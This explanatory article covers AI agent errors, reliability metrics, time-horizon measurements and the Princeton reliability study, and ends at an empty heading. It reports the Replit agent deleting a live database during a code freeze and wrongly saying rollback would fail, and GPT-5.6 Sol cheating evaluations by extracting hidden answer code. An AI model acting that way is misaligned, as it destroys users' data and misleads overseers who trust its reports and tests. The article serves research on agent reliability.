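# Reducing AI agent errors with better models, verification, tools and uncertainty estimates

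## What counts as an agent error, and what could reduce it?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software built around it. The model chooses an action, such as a database query or a payment, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses again, and this repeats until it stops. Companies use agents to write code, handle customer requests and look things up on the web. Because agents change records, move money and delete files, their errors can do more harm than a wrong sentence in a chat window. Developers try to reduce those errors by training better models and by adding tools, checks on the model's work and estimates of when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers disagree about how much each approach can achieve, and about whether the additions still matter once models are good enough.

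### A refund in six steps

Suppose a shop has charged a customer twice and she asks for her money back. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, use a request of this kind to explain their benchmark, a set of 656 test cases for agents that change records. A run that goes well might look like this:

1. The model calls a search tool, which returns the customer's account and two charges, C1 and C2.
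2. It opens both charges and finds the same order and the same amount, $49.99, on each.
3. It reads the refund policy and confirms that C2 qualifies.
4. It calls the refund tool with C2 and $49.99. The tool returns a refund number, R42.
5. It sends the customer a notice that quotes R42.
6. It writes a closing message and stops.

Each pass through the loop is a step, and the full sequence of steps on one task is the trajectory. The trained language model that picks the steps is the base model. Everything around it is the harness (many papers say "scaffold"): the tools, prompts, memory, retries and checks. An agent's test score measures the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes.

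Whether a trajectory contains an error depends partly on what the grader checks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test with simulated shop and airline customers, compares the final database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's replies contain the required information. Yao, Shinn and colleagues point out that an agent could still pass after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy forbids. Lin and colleagues grade more strictly, requiring the agent to have observed the necessary facts about a particular charge before refunding it, so reading $49.99 on charge C1 does not establish the amount of charge C2. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns written manuals into checks on which calls must appear in the trajectory, which must not, and which must come before others.

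Strict grading finds errors that checking only the final state misses, but it can also mark good work as a failure. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

### Six kinds of error

The most obvious error is a wrong action, such as refunding a charge that was not the duplicate or picking the wrong tool. Yao and colleagues read 36 failed runs of GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, on the shop tasks. In 55% of them, the agent filled in a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In one, the customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent failed to find the only lamp in the inventory that matched the request.

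An agent can also leave out a required action, for instance by issuing the refund but never sending the notice. *FAMA* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, lists a case in which the agent receives confirmation to proceed but never executes the action. In the workflows of Lin and colleagues that require several actions, ten combinations of 2026 models and harnesses did only part of the work in 10% to 33% of cases.

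A silent miscalculation is harder to notice. If the model adds up three items wrongly and requests the wrong refund, the payment goes through and no error message appears. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model on the airline tasks of τ-bench.

An agent can make an error by accepting a user's false claim, for example by refunding a customer who says the shop charged her twice when the record shows one charge. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested this with requests such as "delete the folder, it is empty" when the folder's record showed one item. The 27 older agents that reliably acted when the claim was true still acted in 28% of runs when it was false. They acted in 67% of runs when the user made no claim,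 so the false claim seems to have prompted them to check the record. The effect reversed when the claim concerned some other record. When the user said "there is only one reservation" but the search result counted two, a partly different group of 18 agents went ahead in 78% of runs, compared with 65% without the claim.

Breaking a rule is a separate kind of error because an agent can do exactly what the customer wants and still break one. The shop in τ-bench allows only one exchange per order. GPT-4o exchanged the first of two items immediately, so the customer could no longer exchange the second.

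Finally, an agent can stop before the task is complete, which *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls premature termination. This overlaps with the missing action, but a missing action can be a single skipped call in an otherwise thorough run, whereas an agent that stops early may not have investigated anything. Lin and colleagues include cases in which the agent should investigate and then change nothing. Their agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 22% to 63% of those cases.

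The same experiments suggest that agents mostly knew how to carry out an action, such as issuing a refund, but often failed to find out first whether they should. On tasks that needed a single action, between 37% and 67% of the runs in which an agent acted included an action taken before the required evidence was complete. These rates are high partly because the standard is strict, and some of the early actions would have left the database in the right state anyway. When agents gathered the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time.

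### The Replit incident

A well-known failure from July 2025 combined several of these errors. Replit sells a platform on which an agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live company database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out the platform. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent any change to the live systems. The agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

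Most of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent responded to Lemkin's questions with text about having "panicked", which is poor evidence about the cause because the same agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

The company responded with changes to the harness. Masad announced better rollback, a planning-only mode and automatic separation of development databases from live ones. In a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware, he said the separation would prevent such a deletion "categorically". The freeze had been an instruction that the model could fail to follow, whereas the separation puts the live database out of the model's reach.

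### Measuring how often, and how predictably, agents fail

A single success rate hides whether an agent does the same thing twice. Two measures bring this out. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 99.999%, while the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 59%. Pass@5 is useful to a programmer who can run five attempts and keep the one that works, but pass^5 matters to a shop whose next five customers all expect the right refund. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, estimate it from the number of successful runs because the agent's true success rate isn't known exactly. If nine of ten runs succeed,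 126 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain no failure, so the estimated pass^5 is 50%.

Both measures are averages over tasks. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on a tenth also has a 90% success rate, but its pass^5 is 90%. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks. If its chance had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured a little under 25%. Its failures therefore clustered on particular tasks. Errors that tend to occur together are called correlated errors, and they limit how much a second attempt or a second opinion can help.

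Two further measures concern confidence. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues compute discrimination as the share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Suppose an agent gets eight of ten tasks right. If it reports 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the two failures. If it reports 99% on the eight successes and 95% on the two failures, it is badly overconfident, but it ranks all 16 pairs correctly, and a person who reviewed everything below 97% would catch both errors.

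### Why small error rates add up

Long tasks are hard for agents because one bad step can spoil the rest. If all ten steps of a task must succeed, and each succeeds with probability 0.95, the task succeeds with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. This calculation assumes that step accuracy is constant, errors are independent, and the agent never corrects itself (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*).

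Real agents depart from all three. More than 60% of runs will succeed if errors cluster on a few hard tasks. Fewer than 60% will succeed if a mistake in the trajectory makes further mistakes more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found for models that answer without first reasoning at length.

Without the third assumption, we can estimate how much a check helps. If it catches and repairs four in every five faulty steps, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the ten-step task succeeds 90% of the time. A better model with 99% accuracy per step would achieve the same success rate.

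### What each remedy is for

A better base model is meant to reduce all six kinds of error. Developers get one by scaling up parameters, data or training compute. They can also let a given model reason for longer before it acts. Additions to the harness each target fewer kinds of error.

| Error | Addition meant to reduce it | How it would work on the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | Check before the call runs; several attempts and a vote | Software compares the charge in the call with the duplicate on record |
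| Required action never taken | Check of the trajectory against a list of required calls | The run cannot close until the notice has gone out |
| Silent miscalculation | Calculator or code tool | Software adds up the amounts |
| False premise | Lookup tools that show conflicting records; a question to the user | The search lists every charge on the order |
| Broken rule | Permissions enforced by software | The refund tool stays locked until the identity check succeeds |
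| Stopping too early | Completion check that restarts the loop | The harness returns the unfinished items to the model |

Most of these rely on a verifier, which is anything that checks whether work is correct, such as a test, a rule, a proof checker or another model. In a verification loop, the agent acts, observes the result, compares it with what was intended and corrects it before committing. The verifier can also fail, by accepting wrong work (a missed error) or flagging correct work (a false alarm).

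Confidence estimates are for the errors that the other methods don't prevent or catch. An agent that can tell a doubtful refund from a safe one can abstain on the doubtful one, for example by handing it to a person or a stronger model. Abstaining lowers coverage, the share of tasks the agent handles itself.

### Where researchers disagree

Sinha and colleagues argue for better models because small gains in step accuracy compound over long tasks. Under the assumptions above, a model with 99% step accuracy has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has the same chance at 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look like stagnation on a test of short questions, makes the feasible task ten times longer. On this view, continued investment in models may well be worthwhile, and it helps with every kind of task without anyone having to design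 a check for each.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, accept the same arithmetic but argue that splitting a task into minimal steps and correcting errors at each one by voting can replace continual model improvement, much as error correction lets computers work on unreliable hardware. They used this method to complete a task of over a million steps with fairly small models. The method requires someone to define the steps in advance. It also requires the right answer at each step to be more likely than any particular wrong one, because if a model reliably makes the same mistake, voting will select that mistake.

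Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own engineering, as it does in aviation and nuclear power, because an agent can become more accurate without becoming more consistent or better at signalling its failures. In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails, while reliability concerns the nature of its failures. They say their view could be wrong if accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%, because unpredictable failures might then be rare enough to ignore even in high-stakes work. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that accuracy, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

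The first two positions disagree mainly about the easiest way to gain an extra point of step accuracy, which experiments can settle for each task. The third depends on how fast the last few errors disappear, and a trend in average scores provides little evidence about that.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To compare a better model with a better harness, an experimenter has to keep the tasks and cost the same and change only the model or only the harness.

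It is hard to give agents identical tasks. Anthropic found that memory limits on the test machine changed which models succeeded. Under tight limits, an agent that began by installing large software packages crashed before writing any of its solution, while one that wrote the mathematics from scratch succeeded. Answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

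Most additions to an agent require more model calls, so comparisons should account for cost. Making five attempts and taking a vote costs about five times as much as one attempt, so it should be compared with a single run of a stronger model at the same total cost.

Lin and colleagues ran each of five models in two harnesses on the same 570 cases. One model did 4.4 percentage points better in the harness associated with its own family than in a shared one, and another did 6.8 points worse. A study that compared the first model in one harness with the second in the other would have confused the effects of the harnesses with differences between the models.

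Newer models do some of the checking themselves, which blurs the contrast between improving the model and improving the harness. Zhao and colleagues gave agents a search tool that displayed one matching record and mentioned that a second existed. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, agents opened the second record in fewer than 10% of runs at low reasoning effort. At high effort, they opened it in more than 90% and went ahead without asking in under 5%. The newest Claude and GPT models tested, from autumn 2026, always opened it and never went ahead without asking. Developers once had to write a rule into the harness to get this behaviour. Models can now do it without the rule, partly by reasoning for longer, so a comparison has to report gains from longer reasoning separately from gains due to a newer generation.

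A model's own checks still depend on what its tools return. Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer with the same name and zip code to τ-bench, and used a lookup tool that returned only the first match. When the wrong customer came first, two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about one in five conversations.

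## How much longer can an agent work when the model improves?

### The horizon formula

A model that gets each step right with probability p completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. To find the longest task it can finish at a required success rate s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

- p^H = s
- H × ln(p) = ln(s)
- H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues call H the horizon length. For a 50% success rate, ln(s) is −0.693. Dividing that by ln(0.99), which is −0.01005, gives the 69 steps mentioned earlier, and dividing it by ln(0.999) gives the 693 steps. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer.

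The formula rests on the same assumptions as the ten-step example: constant step accuracy, independent errors and no self-correction.

Each doubling of the horizon requires about half the gain in step accuracy that the previous doubling did. A 50% horizon of 10 steps requires 93.3% step accuracy, 20 steps requires 96.6%, 40 steps requires 98.3% and 80 steps requires 99.1%.

Requiring a success rate above 50% greatly shortens the horizon. The model with 99.9% step accuracy has a horizon of 693 steps at 50% success but only 10 steps at 99% success. To finish 69 steps with 99% reliability, a model can average no more than about one error in 6,900 steps.

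### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested real models on a task where almost every error is a failure to carry out simple instructions. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn supplies one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. If the first two words are "doubt" (−64) and "alone" (46), the correct totals are −64 and −18. The model needs no outside knowledge because it has the dictionary, and no plan because the experimenters choose the words.

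The models tested were Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all told to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but accuracy then fell quickly. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

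The models were close to perfect at arithmetic or lookup alone, even over long runs. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to add a given number to their own running total, and faster when they also had to look the number up. Keeping track of a changing total while doing something else seems to have caused the errors.

Larger models lasted for many more turns, even though turn 50 required no more knowledge than turn 1. The benefit did not appear to shrink as model size increased, but the experiment included only three or four sizes in each family, too few to establish how far the benefit continues.

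One possible explanation is that a larger model has redundant internal circuits, which cancel out some of each other's errors. Sinha and colleagues tried to reproduce this redundancy outside the model by sampling several answers from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 at each turn and taking the majority. The samples used about as much text as the model would have used to reason step by step. Voting helped slightly, but less than using a larger model and far less than letting the same model reason. The samples probably shared many of their mistakes, which voting can't remove. Voting at every step has worked much better elsewhere, notably in the million-step task of Meyerson and colleagues.

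### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model changed the total by the right amount, so earlier mistakes could not count against later turns. Accuracy per turn still fell, which contradicts the formula's assumption of constant accuracy.

The models' accuracy might have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because their earlier mistakes led to new ones. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, from none to all, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

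Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy dropped further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. It may arise because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

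Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but even they got worse as the experimenters added errors to it.

Training a model to reason before it answers can stop its earlier mistakes from causing new ones. Qwen3 models trained this way kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The training may also have helped, since it rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes, but this result is less certain because the experimenters had to write artificial reasoning for the earlier turns.

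Deleting all but the most recent turns helped considerably without any change to the model, but only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. An agent handling a refund still needs the policy it read ten steps ago. Telling models to recheck the whole sum at every turn helped the Gemma3 models early on, until the extra text filled their context window. It did almost nothing for the Qwen3 reasoning models, which often made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

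Something similar may happen in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read failed trajectories from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that repeated an earlier mistake until the run failed. They found this pattern in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). These percentages depend on the readers' judgement, and an agent can also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try.

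### How far reasoning extends a single answer

The same researchers then gave models many words at once and found the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 could add more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, handled more than 100. Because V3 and R1 are versions of one model, most of that gain comes from reasoning and the training that taught the model to reason, and very little comes from size.

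Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. They would all have looked equally good on a test of one addition. A list of sums is an artificial task with one correct plan, and a few lines of code would do it perfectly. Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Most evidence about later models comes from software work.

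### Measuring tasks in human time

Software work does not divide into equal steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. The length of task that an agent completes at a given success rate is its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates it:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
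2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon doesn't cover every two-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. The human times are also closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who already knows the project.

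METR introduced the measure in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which reports that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The researchers attribute most of the increase to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. If so, newer models have longer horizons partly because they repair errors, which the horizon formula assumes never happens.

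### Does an agent have a half-life?

An agent may complete an eight-hour task but fail at a sixteen-hour one, even if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) offers a simple explanation. If an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by how long the task takes a human, its success rate halves with each additional fixed amount of work. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task would then have a 25% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one. This is the horizon formula with minutes in place of steps.

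If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close enough to be consistent with a constant failure rate, given the noise.

People did not fit the prediction as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a 6% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20% of them. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he noted that averaging over people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

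Gus Hamilton then reanalysed METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result and gave up the constant rate. Hamilton's curve, known as the Weibull distribution, can be written in terms of the 50% horizon T. The chance of completing a task of length t is

- success = 0.5^((t / T)^k)

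The number k determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, which gives the curve Ord had proposed, and falls over time if k is below 1. At k = 0.6, for example, an agent that has worked for 100 minutes without failing has about a sixth of the failure rate it had after one minute. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with most values around 0.6. For people it was about 0.37.

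The difference between k = 1 and k = 0.6 is small near the 50% horizon and very large far away from it. Here is what the formula gives for a 50% horizon of ten hours:

| | k = 1 (constant rate) | k = 0.6 (typical agent) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

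A lower k is therefore better for very long tasks and worse for short ones. If the formula held exactly, an agent that completed half of all ten-hour tasks would still fail one in a hundred tasks that take a person half a minute. But we shouldn't take the extreme values literally, because the last column implies that a skilled engineer is 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than half a second, which isn't true.

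METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

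### Why the failure rate might fall

A falling failure rate could mean that agents become more reliable once they are past the difficult opening of a task. It could also result from mixing easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord raised in his original paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 47% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on twenty-hour tasks, whereas a constant failure rate would have reduced it to 22% on the longer tasks. The overall failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant on each task.

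METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the mix of tasks matters. The model's 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For much of this work, success depended on the task rather than on chance in a particular run. An operator who could recognise in advance the tasks it always completes, and assigned it only those, would get far better than 50% reliability from the same model.

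Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This result also makes a fixed chance of failure per minute of human time implausible, at least for short tasks.

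### What changed in newer models

In Hamilton's fits, newer models had a lower failure rate at every point in a task, but k hardly changed. If k stays the same, better models will extend the horizon at every success rate by the same factor. Increasing the ten-hour agent's 50% horizon tenfold would also increase its 99% horizon tenfold, from 31 seconds to about five minutes.

High reliability therefore arrives slowly even when progress is fast. At k = 0.6, the 99% horizon reaches ten hours only when the 50% horizon reaches about 11,600 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work. Starting from a 50% horizon of ten hours, that would require ten doublings, which would take about six years at the long-run rate of one every seven months, or three and a half years at one every four months. With a constant failure rate, six doublings would be enough. These figures are extrapolated from a curve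 that nobody has tested at such lengths, and a new way of training models could change k itself.

Claude Opus 4.5 was a possible exception. Its 50% horizon was very good but its 80% horizon was only average, so Ord expected it to have a lower k, closer to the human value. But its estimated k was close to that of other agents, which left Ord "pretty puzzled". This may mean little, because the data for any single model are noisy.

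### METR's latest horizons

The 50% horizon grew quickly in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it and had estimated, rather than measured, how long some of those take humans.

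METR's first time horizons for Opus 4.6, published in February, were 14 hours and 30 minutes at 50% success but only 1 hour and 3 minutes at 80%. METR corrected an error in its method in March, which probably explains why Cotra's figure is lower. The 80% horizon was less than a tenth of the 50% horizon, down from a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. The drop may be noise, since METR says the two horizons have grown at very similar rates over the long run. Still, for someone who needs the agent to succeed four times out of five, the practical limit is tasks of about an hour.

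After that, models began to exceed what the test could reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about what to measure.

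Cheating made the time horizon of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, hard to measure. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected this more often than in any other public model it had run in the same basic harness, and found that the time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated those runs. An agent that cheats this way would also mislead a developer who trusts an automatic test, because it would pass without having done the work.

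In November 2026, METR published an enlarged evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

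The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including from the failed human attempts that METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

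The harness also varies between models in these comparisons. METR chooses one for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, and has used several, including the model developers' own Claude Code and Codex. The horizons therefore measure the length of tasks each model can complete in a harness that suits it. This is useful for someone choosing an agent, but part of the result is due to the harness rather than the model.

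### Longer tasks outside the test suite

Freelance projects are less tidy than METR's tasks. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high reasoning effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

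This is a large improvement on work that nobody designed for an AI to do. But it comes from a combination of newer models, longer reasoning and different harnesses, so we can't tell how much the models alone contributed. An agent that scores 41.3% still falls short on more than half of the projects.

Horizons look much shorter in records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the two companies' internal figures with an extrapolation of METR's trend, which put the leading models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. In a fairer comparison, using the same models, the extrapolation was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

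Naam concludes that tests with automatic scoring greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. The gap is too large for errors in the human times to explain, and METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. But the 26.7 hours was extrapolated from other benchmarks rather than measured by METR. An 80% horizon also depends heavily on how many tasks are impossible for any agent, an objection Naam discusses too. If 15% of the requests at a company were impossible as written, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible at every length, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

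## Do better models behave more consistently and predictably?

A time horizon is an average over many tasks. Someone who relies on an agent also needs to know whether it will behave the same way each time and whether its confidence matches how often it is right. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured these properties in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They found that accuracy had risen far more than reliability.

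### How the Princeton study worked

The agents worked on tasks from two benchmarks. From GAIA, the researchers used 165 questions that require skills such as browsing the web, running code and reading files, each with one short correct answer. From τ-bench, they used the 26 airline tasks whose answers had held up to checking. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also changed the conditions in three ways:

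- GPT-4o rewrote each task five times to imitate how people type. One question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
- Software interrupted one in five tool calls with a fault, such as a timeout.
- Tools returned the same information in a different format, for example "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the trajectories for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

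The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero for every model that supported this setting. Identical runs still differed, because small rounding differences on busy servers can change a model's output.

### Twelve measures in four groups

The study has twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed the groups from safety engineering.

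Consistency is about whether repeated runs agree. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, then

- outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs on a task has p = 0.8, so its score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. The score would be 1 for five successes or none, and 0.04 for two or three. The study then averages these scores over tasks.

An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent. The measure is designed to be separate from accuracy. Suppose one agent always succeeds on the same half of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 50% chance of success on every task. Both are 50% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second about 0.2.

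The study's first version had an error in the formula. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's current results, any task with mixed outcomes scored zero, so four successes in five attempts scored the same as three. Four readers reported the error, and the final paper uses the formula above.

Three other measures of consistency compare an agent's runs by the types of action it takes, the order of those actions, and the time and money it spends.

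Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. If rephrasing the tasks reduces accuracy from 80% to 72%, robustness is 0.9.

Predictability covers calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which combines the first two. The Brier score used here is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that reports 90% confidence loses 0.01 on that task if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

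The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The average excludes safety, which measures how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm this could do, because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe.

### What improved and what didn't

The table shows the tracker's average scores for the five least accurate and the five most accurate of the 15 agents. Higher scores are better in every row.

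| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Same types of action | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Same order of actions | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Similar use of resources | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Robustness to new formats | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.85 | 0.89 |
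| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The largest gains were in calibration and rule-following. The more accurate agents broke a rule on 3% of tasks, compared with 15% for the less accurate ones. The more accurate agents were only slightly better at telling their successes from their failures, and no more likely to repeat the same mix of actions.

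Overall reliability improved moderately over time on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench makes consistent behaviour easier because it offers a fixed set of tools, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

Similarly, most of the leading models handled rephrased prompts well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. The few actions available in an airline task limit the damage from a slight misreading, but an agent that slightly misreads a research question may start with a different search and move further from the answer at each step.

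Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. This may be because τ-bench has a customer whose replies help an agent judge whether it has succeeded, while GAIA does not. But discrimination on τ-bench started very low. For most models, setting aside the τ-bench tasks on which they were least confident was no better than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

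Calibration was also worse on τ-bench, where every model was overconfident. On GAIA, the Claude models were well calibrated, and Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model.

### Why larger models might vary more

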